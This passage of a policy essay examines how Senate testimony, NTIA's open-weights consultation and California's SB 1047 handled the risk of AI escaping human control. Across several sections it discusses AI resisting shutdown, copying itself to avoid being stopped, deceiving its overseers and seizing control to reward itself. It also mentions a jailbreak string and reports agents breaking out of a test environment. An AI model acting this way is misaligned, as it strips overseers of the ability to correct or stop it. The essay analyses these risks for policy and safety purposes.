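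Casado's security argument is that open source is safe because so many people can read the code and spot its flaws. He anticipates the objection that an AI model is a black box whose reasoning nobody can follow, and replies that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". Had that been true, it would have been a strong point for his side, because anyone could have inspected a published model to find out what it was pursuing and detected a tendency to evade control before it did any harm.

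This was false, and at the same forum Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told senators the opposite. He wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that people can look at everything inside a large language model, but that its internals are "largely impossible to understand". Bengio added that developers could not verify which goals their training had put into a system. Publishing a model's weights lets researchers run experiments that a company might not permit on a closed model, but it doesn't let them read the model as programmers read code.

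Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticised the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had used in a newspaper article, and compared the alarm over AI to an earlier scare about the Large Hadron Collider (Omaar, 2023). Newspapers and even some physicists had speculated that this particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but this did not happen.

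The comparison shows that people have been frightened by science over nothing before, but it doesn't show that they are wrong this time, and Omaar doesn't claim that it does. She lists accidents with misaligned AI among the possible causes of catastrophe, along with misuse and the disruption of nuclear deterrence. She also writes that policymakers can't know which experts are right, so they will have to contend with the potential risks. She proposes an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people in all areas), develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if anyone built it.

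Omaar does not discuss open weights. The institute would be most useful if it tested open models before release, because nobody can recall them afterward, but she proposes only voluntary participation by companies.

### Ng's estimate

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made the forum's most careful case against worrying about extinction. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, says that he sees no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and that most arguments for one amount to "it could happen". He writes that he can't prove AI won't cause extinction, just as he can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. So he suggests listing the steps a catastrophe would need, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities.

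He tries this for an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years. In the first step, one of the world's leading AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng gives this a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. Next, the other leading systems fail to notice it or to stop it, which he puts at less than 1 in 100. Finally, the rogue system acquires the means to kill every human being, for instance by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. He puts this at less than 1 in 100 as well. The result is:

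1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

At that rate, he says, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years. He uses the numbers to illustrate the method and admits that some of his assumptions are debatable, but he believes the risk is "vanishingly small".

For the first step, an AI going rogue, Ng gives the example of a system that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides the best way is to get rid of humans. The system is trying to complete its task and has no urge for power or survival. Ng therefore accepts that an AI could turn on people without any drive to dominate, which the no-drive claim overlooks, and disputes only how likely this is. He gives a low figure because he thinks advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. But a system could know this and still act otherwise, as people who commit fraud do.

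Multiplying the three probabilities works only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Once a leading system has gone rogue, the others may guard against it less reliably than usual, because companies train their models in similar ways and several could share the same flaw. A system that could escape their notice would probably also be better than average at acquiring weapons. If each of the three chances were 1 in 10, the risk over a century would be 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times Ng's figure, though nobody has good evidence for either set of numbers.

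Loss of control also covers much more than extinction. By Ng's figures, the chance that a leading system goes rogue and no other system stops it is up to 1 in 100,000, a hundred times his figure for extinction. Such a system could do a great deal of damage without killing everyone.

Ng bases his advice on regulation on a different argument, which compares AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or a laboratory that makes bioweapons, so governments regulate the devices and laboratories, not the motors. He thinks they should likewise regulate uses of AI rather than models, and he criticises the White House for judging a model's risk by the computing power used to train it. The comparison works well for misuse, because a motor does nothing until someone installs it in a machine, but poorly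 for loss of control, where the worry is about systems that choose their own means.

Ng still wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to develop realistic scenarios for hypothesised harms, including an AI takeover, and estimate the odds of each. He also wanted transparency rules for companies with very large audiences. But he opposed any burdensome requirement on open-source software or the development of AI technology, and thought such requirements would protect today's big companies from competition.

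### Danger without hatred

Bengio and Russell had both testified to the Senate before, at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on principles for regulation on 25 July 2023 (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Russell drew on his July testimony for the December forum. In July, by his own account, he had discussed harms from existing systems, such as bias and disinformation, and listed proposals for regulation. He had also outlined part of a hardware-based scheme that would make it impossible to run unsafe AI systems, whether by accident or on purpose.

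In December both men answered the no-drive claim, although the statements by Casado, Ng and Omaar don't contain it. Bengio wrote that AI systems could end up with harmful goals in several ways, and that "this need not involve 'hating' humans or anything similar". A person might instruct a powerful system to make its own survival its main aim, and Bengio noted that some AI researchers have publicly said they would like machines to replace humanity. Developers might also fail to give a system the goals they intended, because nobody knows how to do this reliably. As evidence, he cited a string of characters that, when typed before a request, led ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules.

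Bengio said this could also happen through training. Developers typically reward a system for good behaviour and penalise it for bad. The system may come to treat the reward as the goal, and if it is capable enough, it could take control away from its operators so that it can reward itself. The boat program had a similar but harmless problem, because it pursued the score when its designers wanted it to race. He argued that any of these goals could give a system a reason to preserve itself when people tried to intervene.

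The risk that someone will deliberately give an AI a drive for power matters most for open weights, because anyone can retrain them. LeCun argued that nobody would buy a machine built to dominate, but the person in Bengio's example acts out of conviction and isn't selling anything.

In a footnote, Russell said that the fear of machines becoming conscious, which films have made popular, is a misunderstanding because "competence is the problem". His example was a chess program, which wins by playing better than its opponent. His conclusion would therefore still hold even if Andreessen were right that AI will never come alive.

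Russell's main concern was what he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Designers give a system a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about, and the system pursues that objective. His example is the algorithms that choose posts for social media users. To maximise clicks, he says, they learned to manipulate people and polarise societies. A more intelligent system could also prevent human interference, gather resources or deceive people "in the service of a given objective".

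Russell also had an answer to the evolutionary argument that LeCun and Zador made in 2019. He pointed out that developers train language models to imitate humans, and that the models may absorb "all-too-human goals" as a result. Although natural selection never shaped the models, it shaped the people whose writing they learn from. The models' lack of an evolutionary history is therefore only weak evidence that they don't want power. This doesn't prove that they do, and Russell says that nobody can determine what their objectives are.

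Neither Bengio nor Russell had observed a powerful AI system escape control, and Bengio admitted that confidence in such dangers must have limits until researchers reproduce them in a laboratory. His view of the evidence was fairly close to Casado's, but they disagreed about what should follow from it. Casado wanted those who predicted disaster to produce data before the government acted. Bengio and Russell wanted developers to show that their systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies do with medicines. When there is little evidence either way, the side that has to produce it loses, so the practical outcome depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. The claim that AI has no drive for power would have helped Casado, because it gives a reason to think AI is safe, while his own argument was only that no one had proved it dangerous.

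### What open release would add

Bengio told the forum that publishing the most capable models would "make a loss of control more likely". He gave two reasons. First, anyone who downloads a very advanced model can skip the most expensive part of the work, so many more people could build something uncontrollable, including by accident. Second, nobody would know where the copies were. He wrote that governments know where uranium is, but an open model would sit on countless machines. He had also recommended an off-switch that a regulator could trigger, which would be hard to apply to a model in unknown hands.

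The second reason follows from what publishing weights means, and few advocates of openness would dispute it. The first was a prediction that Llama 2 could not support, because the model was not capable of escaping anyone's control. Bengio limited his argument to very advanced models, so the harmlessness of existing ones did not refute the prediction either.

Bengio also saw danger in closed models. He warned that a single closed system far ahead of all others would concentrate too much power, and that democracies would have no defence if an authoritarian government seized it or its makers lost control of it. He proposed a group of government-funded non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would share information with each other. If one laboratory's system went rogue, the others could use theirs to fight back. LeCun and Ng also counted on good systems to stop bad ones, but Bengio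 wanted a small number of supervised defenders, and a regulator "and not the CEO of a company" to decide whether a powerful model could be open.

Russell's criticism of open models was mainly about misuse, but one of his proposals would also have applied to loss of control. He wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. Regulators would shut down any system that crossed one. For an open model, this meant shutting down every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator terminate it.

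This seems unlikely to work with open weights as people use them now, because anyone able to retrain a model could presumably also delete the termination code, unless the hardware blocked the altered version from running. That may be why Russell had included a hardware scheme in his July testimony. Without one, his rule would in practice have forbidden the release of powerful open models, though he did not ask for a ban.

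The table sets out what each witness said about loss of control and what he or she wanted from Congress.

| Witness | Date | On loss of control | Request to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 19 September 2023 | Future "objective-driven" systems will be more controllable | Don't regulate openness out of existence; agree common standards with other democracies |
| Ding | 19 September 2023 | Badly specified rewards can cause accidents even when everyone means well | Don't rely on vendors alone; involve outside researchers |
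| Casado | 6 December 2023 | Predictions of doom have little or no data behind them | Don't restrict open source or license developers |
| Ng | 6 December 2023 | Extinction through an AI takeover is vanishingly unlikely | Regulate applications; fund agencies to estimate the risks; require transparency from large platforms |
| Omaar | 6 December 2023 | Experts disagree, and policymakers can't know who is right | Explore an institute to detect AGI |
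| Bengio | 6 December 2023 | Possible without any hatred of humans; open release makes it more likely | Require proof of safety; let a regulator decide on open release |
| Russell | 6 December 2023 | A competent system with the wrong objective may resist interference | Require proof of safety before release; enforce red lines on every open copy |

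## What companies wrote to government consultations on open weights

The Senate sessions of 2023 covered AI broadly, so witnesses could choose whether to discuss machines that escape human control. In early 2024 a US agency asked specifically about open weights, under a presidential order that listed evading human control among the dangers of powerful models. Neither Meta nor the US Chamber of Commerce responded that this danger was imaginary. They asked the government to judge open models by marginal risk. The agency later advised against restrictions without taking a view on whether AI might seek power.

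### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. NTIA's *Glossary* gives the full definition of one of the order's central terms, "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, mostly without human labels, and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

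The order gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Or it might do harm by making it possible to escape human control or oversight through "deception or obfuscation".

The definition covered models even if they had safeguards, so a developer could not take a model out of this category by adding them. This was appropriate for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

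Because the third example describes an ability rather than a motive, someone could be certain that AI has no wish for power and still agree that a model skilled at deceiving its overseers fits the definition. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen likewise fits it without wanting anyone to die. The wording could also refer either to a person using a model to hide from the authorities or to a model hiding what it is doing from the people who run it. NTIA later read the clause in the second sense.

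In a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a national security think tank, Paul Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative". He added that the best models already showed early signs of abilities that future systems might have. Unlike NTIA, he did not distinguish evasion of control from the other two dangers.

### What NTIA asked

The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation in February and set a 27 March deadline for comments. NTIA later counted 332 comments, although Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362.

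NTIA asked nine main questions, most with several parts. They leaned towards misuse, and none mentioned AI systems evading human control. NTIA asked how "state or non-state actors" could use open weights to create security risks. It also asked about ways to regain control of weights that had already spread, but not of an AI system that had stopped obeying. Respondents could still have raised the subject when asked which risks were most severe or, at the end, what else NTIA should consider, but they had to think of it themselves or remember the definition.

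NTIA did not ask outright, so silence in the replies is weaker evidence. Respondents were also short of time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that NTIA had refused a request from it and other associations for 60 more days, so businesses could offer only limited comments.

### Meta's reply

Meta's 48-page comment (2024) never discusses an AI system that evades its operators, so it counts as silent on the claim. Its length makes lack of time a less obvious explanation for the omission. When NTIA asked which risks of publishing model weights were most severe, Meta named the risk that the United States would restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them.

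The passage closest to the no-drive claim is in Meta's answer about intellectual property. Meta compared generative AI to the printing press, the camera and the computer, and wrote that "people ultimately are responsible for how to use that tool". It argued that the person who writes the prompt determines the content of the output and decides what to do with it. But it would be a stretch to count this as an explicit statement of the no-drive claim, because Meta was arguing that copyright law should treat a model as a neutral technology, like photo-editing software, and did not extend the comparison to safety.

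Meta's comment also left out LeCun's argument that future "objective-driven" systems would be more controllable, which he had made to senators six months earlier as Meta's chief AI scientist. The comment mentions V-JEPA, a model from Meta's research laboratory, as an example of an objective-driven architecture, but the benefit it describes for such research is efficiency, because new designs might need less computing power and memory.

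Meta's position on openness allowed developers to withhold some models. It had withheld its AudioBox model from general release because people might use it to impersonate voices, and it had not published a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It accepted that a developer might first give a highly advanced model to researchers, so that they had time to understand the risks. Meta could have listed loss of control among those risks without changing its position on openness.

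Meta described tests mostly for harmful content and for help with wrongdoing. More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, trying to provoke it into bad behaviour. They probed for problems including criminal planning, human trafficking, unqualified medical advice and privacy violations, and Meta ran separate tests on weapons. It also wanted the industry to agree on evaluations for many harms, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons, defamation, election interference and self-harm. Evaluators would measure how far a model could "enable/encourage/endorse" each activity. That format suits a chatbot answering a harmful request, but it does not cover a model that misleads its operators while carrying out a harmless one.

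This gap is more serious because Meta told NTIA that it knew of no technical means of regaining control over published weights that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome. Meta wrote that it therefore concentrated on assessing models before release, and afterwards relied on the open-source community to find problems that it could fix in later versions. But if a developer does not test for a danger before release, the community may discover it when nobody can withdraw the model.

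One of Meta's arguments for openness bears on loss of control, though Meta did not connect the two. It quoted researchers who complained that a lack of access to large, cutting-edge models and to information about their training was holding back safety research. People who can examine a model's weights are more likely to discover that it deceives its operators. But a developer can provide much of this benefit by giving the weights only to researchers, as Meta had done with the first Llama model.

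### The Chamber and the word "speculative"

The Chamber, which lobbies for American businesses, sent a short letter that also doesn't mention machines evading control. But it told NTIA that it was "critically important" not to depart from the order's definition, which named evasion of human control. Its concern was that a broader definition might burden researchers and developers whose models were not dangerous enough to meet the existing one.

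The Chamber also urged NTIA to rely on "sound science" and not on "unsubstantiated concerns" that open models increase the risk to society. In support, it cited the website of the Stanford project that produced the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues. That paper excludes AI takeover from its scope, so it can't show whether concerns about takeover are substantiated. The Chamber's appeal to sound science would be a substitute argument if it addressed loss of control, but it was about open models in general, so the letter is classed as silent too.

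The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) used similar language on civil-liberties grounds. It warned that broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks" could undermine democratic values, without specifying in that sentence which risks it meant. In early 2024, "speculative" could have described AI-assisted bioweapons as easily as AI takeover, and Scharre had applied the word to both.

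### How loss of control drops out of a marginal-risk test

Meta and the Chamber both wanted NTIA to assess marginal risk, and so did academics. The calculation is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with open release − expected harm in the comparison case

The answer depends on which harms the analyst counts and whether they compare the open model with older technologies or with closed models.

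Meta used phishing, emails that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious code, to illustrate the comparison with older technologies. Criminals were sending phishing emails long before language models existed. Meta conceded that a model can write sophisticated ones in bulk, but said the damage occurs only when somebody acts on one. Language models are also good at detecting such emails, and protections such as multifactor authentication work no matter who or what wrote the message. Meta concluded that language models do not necessarily increase the risk, and that restricting access to them is the wrong remedy. This conclusion is a little hasty, because if fraudsters send many more convincing emails, more people will probably fall for them.

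Suppose an analyst applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that copies itself to a rented server to avoid a shutdown. There may be no attacker whose skills and resources the analyst can estimate. The closest older technology is perhaps the computer worm, which also spreads by copying itself but can't invent a new plan when its instructions fail. Compared with older technologies, then, such an agent would pose a marginal risk nearly as large as its total risk. A marginal-risk test can therefore account for loss of control, but an analyst who starts by looking for a malicious person never reaches the step of subtracting the risk that older technologies already pose.

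The definition from Kapoor and colleagues has the same effect because it covers only misuse, but the idea does not require that restriction. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) gave NTIA a broader definition, covering any increase in risk "relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". The example of search engines still suggests a person looking for dangerous information, but the definition also allows an agency to count the risk from a system that escapes.

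Comparing an open model only with a closed one can hide the risk of losing control, because the risk common to both cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident if its developer keeps it closed and a 2.1 per cent chance if the developer publishes it. The marginal risk of publication is only a tenth of a percentage point. A regulator who considered only that marginal risk might allow the release, although hardly anyone would want the model to run at all.

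Comparing open models with closed ones is still reasonable, because a rule that applies only to open models should address a risk that openness causes. If a closed model is about as likely to escape, legislators should regulate both. Meta made a version of this argument when it asked the government to focus on "the responsible development of all AI models". But in the same comment it advised against "hard law at this time" and called it premature to require specific measurements, though it supported federal legislation to develop common standards. Following this advice would have left loss of control to general AI rules instead of rules about release, and would have postponed those general rules.

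Lack of evidence is another obstacle. Researchers can test for some kinds of misuse by comparing how far volunteers get with a task when they have a language model and when they have only a search engine. In 2024 nobody could run a comparable experiment on a system capable of escaping, because no such system was known. Meta asked NTIA to weigh the benefits of openness against "cognizable marginal risks", meaning roughly those that an assessor can recognise, and it wanted risk "measured quantitatively and consistently". Those requirements are sensible for a mature field, but when nobody has measured a risk, a reader of the assessment can easily assume there is none.

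None of this requires believing the no-drive claim. An analyst who thought an AI takeover quite likely could correctly apply a misuse-based test and report a low marginal risk, because the test doesn't measure takeover risk. When LeCun told Perrigo that AI would remain subservient, Perrigo could argue with him, but the omission in Meta's comment is hard to challenge because the comment contains no statement about AI's motives to dispute.

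### NTIA's footnote

NTIA's consultation led to the report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024. Its summary mentioned "failures of effective oversight", alongside misuse, as a way open models could cause harm. The report sorted risks and benefits under public safety, geopolitics, society, competition and research, and future uncertainty, with no separate heading for loss of control.

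In a footnote to the definition taken from the order, NTIA called the possibility that AI systems will evade human control, for instance by deception or by copying themselves, an "as-yet speculative risk". It did not describe the examples about weapons and cyberattacks this way. NTIA reasoned that harm from AI evading human control would probably require abilities that no known system had, and broader permissions and resources than people were giving to AI at the time. It cited an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that agents built on language models did well in the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-world use. NTIA concluded that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

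This is quite a careful substitute argument. NTIA relied on capability and access, two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control. It expressed no opinion on the third, propensity, which is the one the no-drive claim concerns, so its reasoning would have been the same if every model had a drive for power, provided that none was able to take it.

This kind of argument stops holding when the technology improves, as NTIA acknowledged by writing "yet". Two years later, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, it was no longer reasonable to leave the subject out on the grounds that agents could do little outside a game.

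The footnote also contains an argument that neither Meta nor the Chamber had addressed. NTIA observed that open models raise "unique considerations" for loss of control, because users can remove superficial safeguards, experiment with a model, and run it with more permissions and in different settings than its developer intended. This is a marginal risk in the strict sense, since it results from releasing the weights and goes beyond the risk from closed models. A company that offers a model through its own service can refuse to let it control a user's bank account or start copies of itself, but if the weights are public, the user decides. NTIA did not take the argument further because the agents of 2024 were so weak.

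### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. Its main reason was that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even with perfect predictions of how well future models would perform. NTIA also saw considerable benefits in openness, which brings more people into AI research, reduces the market power of a few large developers, and lets users keep their data to themselves.

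The reasons in NTIA's summary do not include the no-drive claim. The agency wrote that it based its findings in large part on the comments and on meetings with interested parties, so the companies' views may well have influenced it. But the comments from Meta and the Chamber did not contain the claim either. Meta got most of what it wanted on restrictions by arguing about competition with China, the benefits of openness and the difficulty of measurement.

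NTIA (2024) also limited the advice to "currently available systems" in a fact sheet of 30 July, and the full report left open the option of restricting some future models. The report proposed that the government encourage, and if appropriate compel, audits and disclosures by developers of both open and closed models. Officials would maintain a list of risks, with indicators and thresholds for each. If the indicators became worrying, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

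The plan depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones, and NTIA recommended that the government measure this lag. If the best closed model learns to deceive its overseers reliably and open models take a year to catch up, the government has a year to notice the problem and decide what to do. If open models catch up within weeks, the government may not have enough time to respond.

Commenters disagreed about how far open models lag behind closed ones. Meta thought it impossible to give a general estimate, but argued that the abilities of the two were converging and that open models would match and then exceed closed ones. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for CNAS, suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. If Meta was right, monitoring would give the government very little warning, which weighs against the policy Meta preferred.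 Meta would probably answer that closed models offer no dependable head start either, because thieves or careless employees can leak their weights, a risk it mentioned to NTIA several times.

A longer lag would be useful only if somebody examined the closed models for signs that they could evade control. Anyone using a watch list limited to weapons, cyberattacks and harmful content would miss those signs, however long the lag. The order's definition gave officials a reason to include them, but President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That was less than six months after NTIA published its report.

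## The campaign against California's SB 1047

While NTIA was preparing its advice to monitor open models, California's legislature was moving towards a rule on releasing them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess them for catastrophic risks before release, including both misuse and harm that a model does on its own. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, Fortune (2024) reported. Opponents wrote mostly about open source, start-ups and missing evidence, even though the bill gave anyone who believed that AI has no drive for power an obvious reason to tell lawmakers so.

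### How the bill covered loss of control

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A developer could not release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm".

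The bill's definition of critical harm included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the model's conduct would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence when done by a human.

That last condition let the drafters describe a crime by something that may have no intentions. In February the bill referred to conduct that would violate the Penal Code "if undertaken by a human", and by June it specified a human "with the necessary mental state". On the natural reading, a court would ask whether a person who did the same thing deliberately or recklessly would be guilty, without requiring proof that the model wanted anything. The clause could therefore apply even if everything in Zador and LeCun's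 2019 article is correct.

The bill also required developers to report any "safety incident" to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of its weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Before training began, a developer had to be able to shut the model down promptly and have a written account of when it would do so.

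The legislature's findings, at the start of the bill, mention only misuse, warning that people could use AI to create weapons of mass destruction. But staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told its members that loss of control was at stake. Their analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff quoted those words again when they described the bill as "a strong framework for effective oversight". The bill's opponents therefore had more prompting to discuss loss of control than respondents to NTIA, whose questions had left it out.

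The staff also noticed that a marginal-risk test can miss loss of control. The bill had counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The staff pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's maker "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The committee narrowed the exemption to harms from information that people could find elsewhere, so the marginal-risk test still applied to a model that explains how to make a weapon, but no longer to a model that itself acts.

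### Copies outside the developer's hands

The duty to shut a model down caused the most trouble for open weights, and legislators rewrote it three times. The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody or control "of a person". That person could be a stranger who had downloaded the weights. Read literally, the duty required developers to be able to switch off an open-weight model on other people's computers, which nobody knew how to do. The duty did not apply if the developer had first determined that the model had no hazardous capability.

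The 5 June text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) limited the duty to machines under the control of the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also exempted models under a licence that anyone could accept without negotiating, as open models usually are. Later that month the Assembly committee replaced this wording with a simpler requirement that developers be able to stop the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and any derivatives they controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty did not extend to downloaded copies, which the developer did not control. The staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models people download would contain no "immutable kill switch". In August, legislators made this explicit by applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well.

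Legislators had little choice, since a law can't make a company stop a machine it can't reach. But the same limit applied to incident reports. If a copy of an open model began acting on its own on a stranger's server, its original developer apparently had no duty to report it or stop it. The operator of a computing cluster did need to be able to cut off a customer, but only one using enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than someone would use to run a single copy on a few rented machines.

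For open models, nearly all the protection against loss of control had to come before release. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm, and had to withhold the model if the risk remained unreasonable. This standard was demanding because derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 computing operations. Anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded that limit, and in the final text also cost more than $10 million, became the responsible developer.

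The committee's staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety after so much retraining, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked specifications that they warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The staff compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, whereas the bill held the developer responsible for fine-tuning with up to almost a third of the original computing power. The staff proposed that a state agency adjust the limit from 2027 as evidence came in.

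This argument against the bill is better than most of those its opponents made, and it came from supporters of the bill. It applies whether or not AI has a drive for power. If a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, it might also remove whatever makes the model accept correction, and a developer who tests only the original model learns little about either danger.

### The open-source objection

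The AI Alliance, the coalition that IBM and Meta had launched, was among the first to object. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which it published in May 2024, pointed out that developers have no control over a model "by design" once a third party has downloaded it. The Alliance argued that legislators should explain how a shutdown switch could work for open models before requiring one, which was a fair criticism of the text at the time. It also asked them to limit developers' duties to cases where developers have control. In June, legislators largely made that change to the shutdown requirement.

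That lack of control is also a reason to test a model before its release, but the Alliance recommended that lawmakers shift their focus from model development to applications, especially those that endanger public safety. It did not say who would be responsible if a model did something that no application required.

That June, other opponents called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). Like Meta in its comment to NTIA, they said that openness helps safety research, including interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

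Wiener denied wanting any of this. "I support open source," he told a sceptical audience at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. After further amendments in August, he said he had made significant changes for the open-source community, which he called "an important source of innovation", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The changes were real, but they did not remove a developer's responsibility for derivatives of its model, so a company could still reasonably conclude that keeping a model closed was legally safer.

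That was the main worry of Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), who wrote to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open language models. Their letter is more sympathetic to the bill than the others. They praised its plan for a public computing cluster and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". But they objected that the bill required "reasonable assurance" against critical harms and defined that standard only as something less than certainty. The final text replaced it with a duty of reasonable care, which courts have long applied.

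They also compared an AI model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Open models, they argued, are general-purpose tools too and can't "control the actions of their end users". Like the printing press in Meta's comment to NTIA, the word processor is a good analogy for misuse. It doesn't fit a model that acts with limited oversight, because a word processor doesn't write anything on its own. The three organisations never claimed that AI lacks a drive for power or mentioned loss of control, but in the example they chose, every harm begins with a user.

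Mozilla also issued its own *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), comparing AI to the early internet and warning that the bill would help a few large companies consolidate their hold, "making AI less safe — not more".

The California Chamber of Commerce came closer to stating the assumption about users as a principle. In a passage that the Assembly committee quoted, it wrote that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm" and not with a developer who could not foresee every use. This resembles the third step of the argument from the no-drive claim to release rules, the conclusion that only misuse matters. The Chamber did not argue for this conclusion but assumed that every harm involves a user with bad intentions, although the bill's clause on limited human oversight concerned cases where there might not be one.

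### Meta's letter

Meta had spoken mostly through trade groups in Sacramento until 25 June 2024, when Rob Sherman, its vice president for policy and deputy chief privacy officer, sent a five-page letter. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), this was the first time Meta had spoken out on AI regulation at state level. Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for scenarios they are not equipped to prevent. He predicted that this would discourage companies from releasing open models and leave start-ups with only a handful to choose from.

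The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman's other main argument. He complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and said there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill proposed. Meta had made a similar argument to NTIA in March, saying it was premature to require specific measurements.

Sherman had a point about testing. In 2024, developers had dozens of benchmarks for mathematics and coding, but no accepted way to establish that a model would not evade its operators. His argument applies equally to tests for help with bioweapons, so it is not specifically about loss of control. It also doesn't support release. If nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous, its developer doesn't know that it is safe, and the developer of an open model has to decide whether to release it before anyone finds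 out. The passages that journalists quoted contain nothing about whether AI might seek power.

Wiener responded the same day, saying the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing" and doesn't cover start-ups. He accused some critics of spreading misinformation, especially the claim that developers would go to prison if their model caused harm. Korte and Gardiner traced that claim to critics at Y Combinator. They also reported that Google's Alice Friend had written to legislators that month, saying the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks.

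The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explains that the bill would have let employees report a model capable of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. Existing law mostly protected people who reported a breach of the law. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these whistleblower protections in lengthy letters to lawmakers. Yet the employees who test a model are the people most likely to notice first that it is evading its operators. The bill's final text protected these employees even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

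### Andreessen Horowitz's letter

Andreessen said publicly in 2023 that AI "doesn't want" anything. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) did not use this idea in its 14-page letter to Wiener, dated 2 August and signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm was replying to a public letter in which Wiener accused it and Y Combinator of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

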